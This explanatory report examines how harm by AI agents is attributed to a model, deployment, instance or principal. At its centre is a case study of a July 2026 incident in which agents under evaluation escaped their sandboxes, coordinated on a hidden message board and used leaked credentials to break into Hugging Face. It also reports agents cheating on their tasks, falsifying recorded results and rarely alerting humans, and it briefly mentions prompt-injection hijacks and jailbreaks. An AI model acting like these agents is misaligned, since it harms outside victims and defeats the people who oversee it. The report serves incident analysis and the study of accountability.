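# Model, deployment, instance or principal: choosing the unit of attribution for harm done by AI agents

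## What are the four candidate units, and what does the choice decide?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act on the world. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans a step towards its task, takes the step with whatever tools it has, observes the outcome and repeats. Agents already write software, handle customers' queries and spend money, and some of what they do causes harm. The unit of attribution is the thing to which people assign a harmful act, either to stop it or to make someone answer for it.

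There are four main candidates. The *model* is a set of trained weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. The *deployment* is a model set up for use with particular instructions, tools, safeguards and permissions. The *instance* is one running copy, with its own context and task. The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an instance acts. People don't always separate these in ordinary speech, so "ChatGPT did it" might mean the weights, the product or one conversation.

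### One payment, from weights to customer

Visa explains its service for AI purchases with the example of Julie, an imaginary cardholder who asks her AI agent to find and buy a pair of shoes. Her purchase involves all four units and a few other things that people easily mistake for them.

The model is the lowest-level unit. Its *developer*, the firm that trained it, produced a file of weights that does nothing until someone runs it. The same weights may underlie Julie's shopping agent, a tutoring program and a coding tool. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) treats two deployments of the same weights as the same thing at the level of the model, even where they behave differently.

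A *deployer* is the firm that offers or runs a deployment. In Julie's case it writes the standing instructions, connects the model to shops and a payment service, and sets spending limits. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common form of reliability evidence for agents in finance. It attaches the evidence to the deployment rather than to the model or the vendor, because an agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with live credentials. It identifies a deployment by the model and its version, the harness (the software that runs the loop) with its policy settings, the tools, the credentials and roles, the environment, an accountable owner, and the time at which this configuration was in force. The time matters because if the deployer adds a tool or widens a permission overnight,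 the evidence from the day before may no longer hold.

When Julie types her request, an instance starts. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, define an instance by its history of interactions, its tools and its memory for a particular user, and compare it to one of many copies of a program running on the same computer. They add that an instance need not have its own hardware, since a data centre can process requests from several instances in one batch on the same chip.

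Before the instance can pay for anything, it needs a *credential*, which is a key, token or certificate that lets its holder use an account or service. Visa describes the steps in its developer documentation. Julie enters her card, and Visa issues a token that stands in for the card number, so the deployer doesn't have to keep the real one. Her bank may check that she is the cardholder, for instance with a one-time code. She then sets up a passkey, a cryptographic key tied to her phone or computer. This setup happens once per card. When she has chosen the shoes, she approves the purchase with the passkey. The agent then fetches payment credentials for that amount at that shop and passes them to the shop's checkout.

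Visa describes the token as bound to the agent, but "agent" here means a brand. The party that requests tokens is either a "single branded agent" or an intermediary acting for several agent providers that have no requestor identifiers of their own, so one identifier may cover several brands. The enrolment steps also identify a card and a device, but not the running copy of the agent. If two copies were shopping for Julie at once, both would presumably use the same token.

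Credentials give access to *accounts*. An account is a service's record of who a customer is, what they may do and what they owe. Buying Julie's shoes involves at least two, her account with the deployer and her card account at the bank. If the deployer rents the model from another firm, the deployer's account with that firm is a third. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) studies this last kind. The firm that hosts the model can log every call to it against an account, but it sees only the calls, not what the agent then does in a shop or on a website.

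The last candidate is the principal, Julie. This case is simple because she is also the customer and the person who pays. When an employee's agent orders supplies, it acts for the company, and Chan and colleagues suggest that the employee, the managers who review the agent's actions and the company might each bear some of the responsibility.

### Why the levels do not nest

In real systems, the units overlap in nearly every way instead of forming a strict hierarchy in which each deployment uses one model, each instance belongs to one deployment, and each instance serves one customer.

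A single task can draw on several models. Chocron and colleagues mention a lone operator who combined Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. Otsuka and colleagues note that one configuration may also run as thousands of simultaneous instances. An instance can start others, known as subagents, to do parts of its task, and it is unclear what a shop or a bank should want to know about a subagent it deals with. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes leaving a recent meeting of internet standards engineers with the impression that the field has not always been precise about the difference between the identity of a piece of software and the identity of one instance of it.

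Credentials do little to distinguish one copy from another. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use with one another. Instances that share a key look alike to the service they call. Some agents also serve several people at once, as when a team shares one assistant. Reid and colleagues list such multi-user agents and shared credentials among the things that break the link between an act and the person who authorised it.

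It can also be hard to tell where a deployment begins and ends. At the bank BNY, 20,000 employees are building agents on a shared platform called Eliza. Hsu and colleagues do not count such a platform as a deployment, because its tools vary from session to session and its set of agents keeps changing. They want one statement for the platform, limited to what none of its agents can do, and a separate statement for each agent.

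The firms' roles also overlap. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), model developers use their most capable models internally first, across the whole organisation. A firm that uses its own model to work on its own code is developer, deployer and principal at once. The case of Julie's shoes, by contrast, could involve a developer, a separate deployer, a token intermediary and Julie.

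### Stopping the harm and answering for it

The choice of unit decides how to stop further harm and who answers for the harm already done. Someone usually has to stop the harm within minutes or hours. Settling who answers for it takes months and means deciding who repays the money, whose insurer pays and who loses a licence. Reid and colleagues make a related distinction between causal attribution, which identifies the agent that caused the harm, and principal attribution, which identifies who authorised it.

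To stop harm, people need a unit they can turn off immediately, on little evidence, and turning it off has to disable whatever could continue the damage. To decide who is accountable, they need a unit that will still exist next year, has money or a reputation to lose, and could have prevented the harm.

Switching off an instance may work very well if it alone is misbehaving, but suing it is hopeless because it owns nothing and may vanish when its task ends. A principal such as Julie can repay a merchant, but she can't stop the payments while she is asleep at three in the morning, so they continue until somebody cancels the token. The token is none of the four units, yet it is often the most practical thing to freeze, because cancelling it stops every copy that holds it without anyone having to work out which copy did the harm. Cancelling it does not show who was at fault.

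Some incidents call for only one of the two jobs. Chocron and colleagues describe a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that floods another company's service with requests. The company can block the traffic without learning whose agent it was, but blocking it doesn't reveal whom to bill. Flanagan's example is an agent that books a trip over budget. By the time the traveller notices, there may be nothing left to stop, and the dispute is only about who pays the difference. She concludes that different purposes may require very different information about an agent, and that some may not require identifying it at all.

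A mistaken freeze also does less harm than a mistaken judgment of blame, because a freeze is provisional. If a deployer suspends a few hundred innocent customers for two hours while it finds the guilty account, many people would call that prudent, and the customers get their service back. A judgment that made the same customers pay for the fraud would be indefensible. So it can make sense to freeze a broader group than the one eventually blamed. Conversely, a developer might bear much of the blame for a flaw in the weights, yet nobody would want to switch off the model everywhere, because too many hospitals and payrolls depend on it. A deployer that pulls its product is not admitting fault by doing so, and may turn out to owe nothing.

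There is a case for using one unit for both purposes. Hsu and colleagues include the accountable owner in their definition of a deployment, so the same record identifies what to switch off and who has to explain it. This seems right for a bank that runs its own agents for its own business. It works less well for a product with a thousand outside customers, where the owner of the deployment did not choose the task and may never have seen it. Naming the deployer as accountable then establishes whom to call, but not whether the customer, the deployer or the developer should bear the loss.

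Different parties tend to hold the evidence for the two jobs, which separates the jobs further. The victim of an agent sees its actions, the accounts it used and its network traffic, while the firm that hosts the model sees the calls and the account behind them. Chocron and colleagues argue that neither can link the harm to an account on its own, and that existing investigations work but are too slow to repeat for every incident. The Singapore Consensus is more optimistic about attribution, where it finds the strongest agreement so far, through credentials specific to each agent. It describes the means of detecting and remedying harm as less mature. The two assessments are probably about different agents, since a credential helps with an agent that presents one, and Chocron and colleagues worry about agents that give no hint of where they came from. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How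 to Count AIs*, call the link from an AI's action to a responsible human "thin identity", and distinguish it from "thick identity", the harder task of telling one AI agent from another.

### An invented example

In this invented example, three deployments use one developer's model. Together they have 100,000 customers and 500,000 running instances. One deployment is a purchasing assistant, similar to Julie's shopping agent, with 1,000 customers and 5,000 instances. One of its customers runs 20 instances, and one of those, labelled a1, sends fraudulent payments.

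The payments can plausibly be attributed to any of the four units. The model's weights produced every decision that a1 made. The purchasing assistant gave a1 its tools and its permission to spend. Instance a1 made the payments, and as far as anyone knows, no other copy did. It made them on behalf of the customer. Which of these facts matters for blame depends on information that nobody has on the first night. The customer may have told a1 to commit the fraud. A web page may have carried hidden instructions that hijacked a1, in which case the customer is a victim too. The deployer may have forgotten to set a spending limit that would have stopped the payments, or training may have left a flaw in the weights that the other 499,999 instances share. Whoever decides what to shut down has to choose a unit before learning which of these is true.

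The invented case also specifies how many AI actors are involved, which real cases do not. Arbel and colleagues open their article with a scenario set in 2030, in which a householder lets a Claude agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult a GPT-7 service, while a cluster of small Qwen agents probes the router and the home's Alexa coordinates with the rest. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the Qwen agents no longer exist, nobody claims the Claude build that approved one of the routings, and it is unclear even how many AI actors were involved.

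## What did the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face look like at each level?

The same counting problem arose on a larger scale in a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents stayed inside its systems for about two and a half days. Hugging Face described a single agent, OpenAI described two models, and outside investigators counted about 700 agents. These descriptions are compatible because each uses a different unit.

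Most of the public evidence comes from two documents dated 26 August 2026. The first is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The second, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines what the agents did and how they reasoned. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment apart from free use of its models, and agreed to let OpenAI redact non-public information.

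### From a benchmark to a break-in

OpenAI was running the agents through ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task identifies a software flaw that the agent must turn into a working attack. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed computing environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves.

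All the agents could reach Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and they eventually used it to get past their isolation. Many workloads (jobs in OpenAI's research environment) shared a credential for the service by design. The trouble began in May, when agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another on Artifactory. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged odd network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

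On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the service down. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it and stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. In effect OpenAI had restricted a credential and a service but not the models, and the fix worked for about a day. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again and were building a new message board, which did not depend on the shared credential. OpenAI notes that agents running its internal research model had been trained during the weeks when the earlier board existed. The rebuilt service also had flaws that OpenAI didn't yet know about, so a habit learned in training is only part of the explanation.

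OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this round, using several models. About 1,200 of them found the main message board, which served as shared memory (a store that several instances can read and write). They had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. At first they mostly discussed their tasks and ways to cheat on them. On 10 July one agent found working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and posted the credentials on the board.

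The attack grew quickly on 11 July. Agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, collected further credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

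### What the investigators counted as one agent

Wijk and colleagues used a copy of 1.2 million entries from the message board, which they pieced together into the 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript contains the actions and written reasoning of a single run, so they defined an agent as one run, which this report calls an instance, whatever name it used on the board.

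To check that they had the right runs, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the source of each. They traced 93 messages to the exact steps that produced them, and six more only to a run. The main set of transcripts contained 1,074 runs of the internal model and 122 of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells. They estimated that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the internal model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

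The figure of 700 attackers depends on a fairly broad test, and a stricter one would give a smaller number. The investigators had Sol read the transcripts and flag any agent that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly instrumental to the attack, such as searching for exposed credentials. An agent that briefly looked for a password therefore counts the same as one that took over a server.

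The participation rate depends even more on which agents are counted in the denominator. OpenAI redacted some figures about the scale of the runs, but if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 3.5% of the launched agents joined. Among the 533 agents that had already been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. Someone could cite the higher rate to blame the model or the lower rate to excuse it, but neither settles what copies elsewhere would do.

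The investigators acknowledge several weaknesses in their evidence. They could not read thousands of pages of agent reasoning in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They caught these agents making mistakes and could not rule out that some had misled them. Many transcripts have gaps, and the data cover a little over 90% of the activity on the main board. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded results of their actions, apparently as small tests. The investigators had no access to the internal model, and their mandate ended at 13 July, six days before OpenAI's own alarm went off.

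### Successors, borrowed names and a refusal

Counting runs gives a definite number, but it fits some of the events badly. The agent that founded the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, a second run arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and named itself PHASEONE[big] to distinguish itself from the first (the brackets mark a redaction). PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the research, and in its reasoning the second run treated PHASEONE10841 as its predecessor.

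PHASEONE[big] later directed work by hundreds of agents. While active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled, nine had received work that traced back to it. PHASEONE10841 was still carrying out experiments later on the day it handed over to PHASEONE[big], so the two runs overlapped. They are two agents if we count by runs, but whether the second continued the first in a sense that matters for blame is a question about identity that we can't resolve from a log.

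Names misled both the investigators and the agents. Wijk and colleagues at first thought the name "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of a project. After reading more transcripts, they found that a name on the board usually belonged to one run throughout, with occasional mix-ups. On 13 July one agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted response. Agents then began signing messages with cryptographic keys, and by the end of that day 19 of them had posted keys and sent 429 signed messages. The signatures helped only readers who checked them, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking its signature.

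Even a single run did not always have a continuous history. The agents' computing environments sometimes reset, which returned an agent to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. One agent found messages it had written and reasoned that it did not remember sending them. Another agent's script was still posting about three and a half hours after that agent's transcript breaks off. The transcript may be incomplete, but the example suggests that an instance's effects can continue after it has stopped, which would complicate using the instance as the unit of attribution.

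Because the agents shared credentials, it is hard to say which instance broke in. An agent called 38148c posted the first working credentials, of which OpenAI counts 14 and Wijk and colleagues mention two. The same agent later found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server, but a different agent, JAN183411, was the first to run commands there. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the attack to "an instance" of its internal model in one passage, which is hard to reconcile with different agents having taken the decisive steps. One Sol agent read ten protected rows of a dataset with a credential it had picked up from the board. Attributing that act to an instance requires deciding how much of it to assign to the agent that used the credential and how much to the agent that posted it.

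A *lineage* is a record of which instance started, copied, informed or empowered which other, and it would at least provide the facts for that decision. Here the investigators could reconstruct part of the lineage because OpenAI had kept the board and the transcripts, neither of which Hugging Face had.

At least one agent on the board noticed that another had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. More often, agents recognised the problem and carried on. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some participants also ruled out certain actions. When an agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, an agent signing as 38148C, apparently the one that had posted the stolen credentials, vetoed the idea as social engineering. Wijk and colleagues found that three to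 six agents considered alerting a human, but they found none that tried.

Blaming individual runs would separate the run that refused from the 700, which seems fair to the run that refused. But someone would have to read each transcript before acting, and the transcripts were often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

### Two models, one deployer and no willing principal

Agents running OpenAI's internal model carried out most of the attack. OpenAI describes this model as comparable in scale to Sol and trained for persistence and working with other agents, among other things. OpenAI also lists what four Sol agents did on Hugging Face's systems: one tested exposed credentials and created a repository, one repeated another agent's method to run code on a worker, and two took small amounts of protected data.

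Some evidence implicates the internal model's weights in particular. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from one of its training runs and found that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply as training went on. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. Every copy of the finished model would carry whatever tendency this produced.

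The deployment also mattered a great deal. OpenAI supplied the impossible tasks, the shared service and very large budgets, and it switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its products. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model breaks into infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products could reduce this tendency by more than a factor of 100. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in showing that its products are safe. But if the results are even roughly right, attributing the attack to the model alone leaves out most of what made it likely.

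Attribution at the level of the principal looks easy, because OpenAI was also the developer and deployer. It had asked for a benchmark result and told the agents to use only the specified flaw, and nobody there asked for an attack on another company. Once on the board, the agents also took assignments from one another. Wijk and colleagues had Sol tag the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with several tags allowed per agent. Sol tagged 97 as interested in how the test was scored, 25 as acting on a direct assignment or division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help peers or the collective. Many agents were trying to get around a check on their methods that OpenAI was not in fact running.

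The agents acted through the accounts of Hugging Face users and of a customer of an outside storage service. They also took over a computing environment that someone else was renting from Modal, a cloud provider. Treating the account holders as the principals would have meant blaming several victims who had no part in the attack.

### How two investigations became one

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributed the attack to an "autonomous AI agent system" that worked through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse but could not tell which model was involved, or whether the attacker used a hosted model or one with freely available weights. It had already reported the case to law enforcement.

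The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity inside its research systems. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym but had no sign yet of a connection with Hugging Face.

Credentials and an account at an outside storage service linked the attack to OpenAI on 20 July. Agents had been using the account as a staging area, and OpenAI's responders had preserved files from it. They found Hugging Face credentials among these files and warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also come across the same account and the network name of OpenAI's package service. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

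Chocron and colleagues describe a similar division of evidence between victim and host. The match identified the organisation within a day of OpenAI's alert, but identifying the instances took weeks of work on transcripts that only OpenAI held. The match also depended partly on luck, since OpenAI looked in the storage account because of a separate break-in on its own network.

Hugging Face continued to describe the attacker as a single agent after learning who was responsible. In a later timeline, which skybrian excerpts in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company still wrote of "an autonomous AI agent", now "driven by a combination of OpenAI models". It had recovered about 17,600 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters. Attributing all of them to one attacker is workable for a defender who has to close security holes and replace keys.

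### What OpenAI shut down

OpenAI's response began with the evaluation and soon widened. The table sets out the main steps by unit, as OpenAI reports them.

| Unit | Measure | Date in July |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | No agent singled out; running agents stopped together with their evaluation | 19–20 |
| Accounts and software that agents had created | 22 administrator accounts removed, six pods (bundles of running software) terminated | 20 |
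| Shared memory | 311 repositories used for the message board disabled | 20 |
| Deployment | Active ExploitGym runs stopped, new ones blocked | 19–20 |
| Whole sandbox environment | All outbound network access denied at first; package service removed | 20 |
| Model family | All workloads reported shut down and weights locked; one overlooked version shut down later | by 23; 29 |
| Internal model and its derivatives | All training and use stopped | 25 |
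| GPT-5.6 Sol as a commercial product | No suspension listed | none |
| Principal | OpenAI informed Hugging Face, then the public | 20–21 |

Freezing individual instances would have achieved very little by then. The agents that coordinated the attack had stopped on 12 July, a week before the alert, and those still running on 19 July were causing new problems on OpenAI's own network. Stopping the evaluation was a much better option. Responders began to do this about five and a half hours after the alert, without having to work out which agents were responsible.

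The network block went further and also stopped research jobs unrelated to the attack. The *reach of a freeze* is all the instances, accounts and customers it stops, whether or not they were involved in the harm, and here it was wide. OpenAI accepted slower research as a result. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI adds that it delayed its training runs for frontier models.

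Shutting down "the model" took longer, partly because the term could refer to several things. OpenAI had to find the saved versions of the weights, called checkpoints, and the models derived from them. It found one more version on 29 July, six days after reporting that the family had been shut down.

On 19 July, in a separate evaluation, agents running a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI says this model belonged to the same family as Astra, its next model, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. It does not say whether this model was part of the family it shut down. Locking only the weights used to attack Hugging Face would have left these agents running and able to use that material. Clearing out the package service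 would have stopped them from using it, whatever weights they ran on.

OpenAI is now building software to halt evaluations by type of workload, type of agent or task. Each of these covers a group of instances rather than a single one.

### Did customers lose access to GPT-5.6 Sol?

OpenAI apparently did not withdraw Sol's weights from use. Fortune (2026) reported that Sol was OpenAI's most powerful publicly available model when the company disclosed the incident. OpenAI says that the agents' activity did not affect the function or availability of its products, and its long list of countermeasures does not include interrupting Sol's commercial service. Wijk and colleagues were also using Sol heavily at OpenAI's offices in late July and August.

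OpenAI therefore locked the internal model's weights and stopped all use of them, but for Sol it stopped only the evaluation and left the product alone. It stresses that the Sol agents in the evaluation ran without the filters and other safeguards that customers' copies have, which amounts to choosing the deployment as the unit of attribution for Sol. This choice also avoided cutting off paying customers who had done nothing wrong, whereas only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the internal model.

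OpenAI's decision to leave Sol running may well have been right. Sol's agents made up only about a twentieth of the attackers, and Wijk and colleagues think the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the attackers' actions, though they did not test this. But OpenAI built its own test of the commercial safeguards only after the incident, so when it made the decision in the first days, it was probably relying on what it expected those safeguards to do.

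## When do two running copies count as the same agent?

The Hugging Face investigators got a definite number by counting runs, but that number didn't show whether the second PHASEONE agent continued the first. This question rarely comes up with people. A person has one body, one memory and one character, which normally stay together for life, so a court doesn't have to decide which of them makes someone the person who signed the contract. In AI systems they can be separated, because software can copy a running instance, pass its notes to a new one, or put a different model behind an old name. Each time, someone has to decide whether the result is the same agent.

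### Five cases

Suppose a firm has an AI agent plan a conference. Halfway through, the software copies the running instance with its whole context, and one copy books hotels while the other books flights. A *fork* like this one copies a running instance, with some or all of its context, into two or more that then run separately.

The instance might instead run out of budget and write a page of notes, which a fresh instance of the same deployment uses to continue the job, much as the second PHASEONE agent did. Two employees might each start an instance, with both instances reading and writing the same notebook. Or the deployer might replace the model overnight, so that a new model works from the old conversations under the old name.

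The firm might also have two instances of the same model argue for and against an expensive venue, with a judge deciding between them. AI researchers call this arrangement "debate" and hope it will help people check answers they couldn't easily check alone.

### Six tests of sameness

One way to decide is to compare the copies' weights, since copies with the same weights share any flaw that training left in them. They may also share unwanted goals and coordinate more easily, because they represent things internally in the same way. Anyone using this test must decide whether variants count. A strict version requires identical parameters, while a looser one also counts every model that developers have fine-tuned (trained further) from the same original.

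A narrower test is whether both copies descend from the same earlier instance. Two branches of a fork share everything up to the split, which can include decisions the original had made but not yet carried out. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) discuss an example in which Anthropic's Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". Internal activity representing "rabbit" appeared before the line began and steered the wording towards that ending. If someone had copied the instance at that moment, both branches would presumably have worked towards ending the line with "rabbit".

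How much the branches share depends on how the copy is made. In the usual kind of language model, two contexts produce the same internal activity only for the identical text at their start. If someone pastes the old transcript below a new instruction, the model recomputes everything after that instruction, and the result may differ.

The test of continuous memory and goals has the longest history. Arbel and colleagues trace it to John Locke. In their account of his approach, beliefs and desires belong to one thinker if they interact in the way mental states normally do. The argument for the test is that memory and goals keep behaviour consistent over time. An instance that remembers promising to pay a hotel, and still intends to, will behave like the agent that made the promise, while a copy with identical weights that has lost the memory and the intention will not.

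Beckmann and Butlin argue for looking at the *persona*, a stable profile of dispositions that reads as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. The helpful assistant is the usual persona. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, can make an instance behave as if it had suddenly acquired a new character, and the persona then predicts what happens next better than the weights or the conversation do. Researchers can also roughly measure personas. In one experiment, they had three open models play 275 characters and recorded the average internal activity for each. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 dimensions, out of the thousands available, accounted for 70% of the variation among the characters.

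The fifth test is whether the same party controls both copies, meaning that it gives them instructions and can stop them. That party is usually the principal, but after a hijack it is the attacker, even though the weights, memory and account are unchanged. The argument for this test is that, if the aim is to find someone who could have prevented the harm, it makes little difference whether that person used one copy or fifty.

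The last test is whether the instances draw on the same pool of resources. Arbel and colleagues argue for this test from what they call the resource constraint thesis. An AI agent needs resources such as money and energy whatever its goals, and it cannot run without computing power. When one agent wastes shared resources or a court takes a fine from them, every agent that depends on them loses. An agent that controls a pool therefore has a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. If this is right, a shared pool is evidence of shared goals, and it is far easier to observe than the goals themselves. But this is a prediction about agents that manage their own property. Today, instances usually share an account because a person found it convenient.

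### How the cases come out

The table applies each test to the conference agent in the case where the firm pays for everything and both employees use the same deployment.

| Test | Fork in mid-task | Fresh instance with inherited notes | Two instances, one memory | New model, old memory and name | One model, two opposed roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
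| Descent from the same earlier instance | Yes | No; only the notes pass on | No | Disputed; the transcript passes on, the internal state does not | No, if they start separately |
| Continuous memory and goals | Each continues the original; they soon differ from each other | Partly, depending on the notes | Partly; one notebook, two tasks | Largely, as far as the records go | No; the goals conflict |
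| Same persona | Yes, at first | Probably | Probably | Only if the new model reproduces it | Doubtful |
| Same controller | Yes | Yes | The firm, yes; the employee, no | Yes | Yes |
| Same pool of resources | Yes, until someone divides the budget | Yes, if it takes over the budget | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tests agree best on the fork, but even there the copies clearly count as the same agent only at the moment of copying. In the other four cases, the tests conflict from the start. Nearly everything here counts as one agent under the tests of control and resources, because a single firm controls and funds all of it. That answer is enough for someone who wants the hotel bill paid, but it doesn't help an engineer work out which process to stop.

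The debate shows that the right test depends on what we are worried about. If the developer trained the model by rewarding whichever side won, the two instances have opposed aims for as long as the debate lasts, and we can predict their behaviour better by counting them as two agents. But if the firm relies on one instance to catch the other's mistakes, it would be unwise to count them as two independent opinions, because they have the same weights and may well miss the same mistakes.

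When a firm replaces its agent's model, the customer can still complain to the same firm about the same records, but a flaw in the old weights may be absent from the new ones.

### Is the agent the conversation?

Most people who chat with an AI system would say they are talking to one thing throughout. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that this thing is a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, where the prefix leaves open whether there is a real mind. He thinks the quasi-agent is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than as a model or a piece of hardware.

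Beckmann and Butlin describe his reasoning. He rules out the model because it is an abstract object, does not change during a conversation, and behaves too differently across contexts to have one coherent character. He also rules out hardware, because instances share chips and a service may compute one reply in New York and the next in Texas. A *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs in one conversation on whatever hardware, avoids both sets of problems.

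But a service can also switch models between replies, for example from a fast model to one that reasons for longer. The conversation would then contain two virtual instances. Chalmers therefore prefers the *thread*, a sequence of virtual instances, each continuing the conversation from the one before. On this view, the conference agent is still the same agent if it gets a new model but keeps its old conversation.

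Beckmann and Butlin disagree, concluding that a conversation with a change of model probably contains two minds in succession. As a model processes text, it stores a set of vectors (lists of numbers) for each token, and later steps draw on them. Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 separate links to the 100 earlier positions when the open model Llama 3 70B makes a prediction at the 101st token. A different model can't use these vectors, so it has to process the transcript from the beginning and build its own. Anything the old model had planned but not yet written may be lost. For example, if the old model had planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the new one might use a different word.

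Some argue that a plan survives when a conversation moves to another server running the same model, because the model usually has to rebuild its stored vectors there but ends up with nearly identical ones. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing persists even in this case, because only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next. He calls the lasting conversation partner an illusion. The stored vectors seem to be a good reason to doubt that the connection is so thin, though they don't establish that anything has a mind.

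The thread is useful to incident investigators because it leaves a transcript. A fork is still a problem because it produces two threads with the same opening, and calling each a thread doesn't settle whether either is the original.

### One thing cannot be identical with two

Philosophers were debating what happens when one person becomes two long before software could split in this way. Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, discusses a case imagined by the philosopher David Wiggins, in which surgeons divide Parfit's brain and put each half into a new body. Both resulting people have his character and seem to remember his life. We may suppose that he would have survived if only one half had been transplanted and the other destroyed, since people have lived on with half a brain.

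If the man has died, then two successful transplants have killed him, though one would have saved him. Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" Perhaps the man is one of the two resulting people, but the halves of his brain are exactly alike, so nothing could make him one rather than the other.

The original person also cannot be identical with both resulting people, even though they have equally good claims to be him. Call him P and the resulting people A and B. If P = A and P = B, then A = B. But A and B are different people, who could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met.

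Parfit takes seriously the idea that A and B are one person with a divided mind. He imagines being able to disconnect the halves of his brain at will during a maths exam, work on a different calculation with each, and then reunite them to write up the better result. He is happy to speak of one person in this case because there is only one body and the division is short. He thinks speaking of one person would lose its point if the halves separated permanently and developed differently. A forked agent whose branches return their results to a common context within a minute resembles the exam, while two branches that run for a month on different jobs resemble the operation.

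Parfit sets identity aside and examines the relations that normally accompany it. *Psychological connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention. *Psychological continuity* needs only overlapping chains of such links, so someone who remembers nothing from the age of five can still be continuous with that child through the years between. Connectedness comes in degrees, and both relations can branch. When P branches into A and B, P is related to each in the way that would have counted as survival if the other had never existed. According to Parfit, this relation contains everything that matters in ordinary survival.

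Parfit can still explain why we talk of identity in everyday life. When continuity does not branch, it gives us good grounds to say "the same person". When it does branch, we should drop that phrase and attach the importance of identity directly to each branch. A footnote, which matters a good deal for AI agents, adds that continuity in Parfit's sense runs in one direction of time, so each branch continues the original, but the branches do not continue each other.

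The philosopher David Lewis tried to defend the view that identity matters by arguing that there were two people all along, who shared a body until the operation separated them. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit replied that he still did not believe one could hold both that continuity is what matters and that identity is. Lewis's way of counting would also be awkward for software, because the number of agents running this afternoon would depend on how many copies somebody makes tomorrow.

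Parfit observes that nobody expects "Is it the same machine?" to have an answer in every case. People have to agree on which instance came from which, and how much of the earlier one's memory and intentions the later one kept. Once they know this about the conference agent, there is nothing more to discover about whether the hotel branch "really is" the original. They may still have to decide what to call it, for example because a contract mentions "the agent".

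### Can responsibility follow descent?

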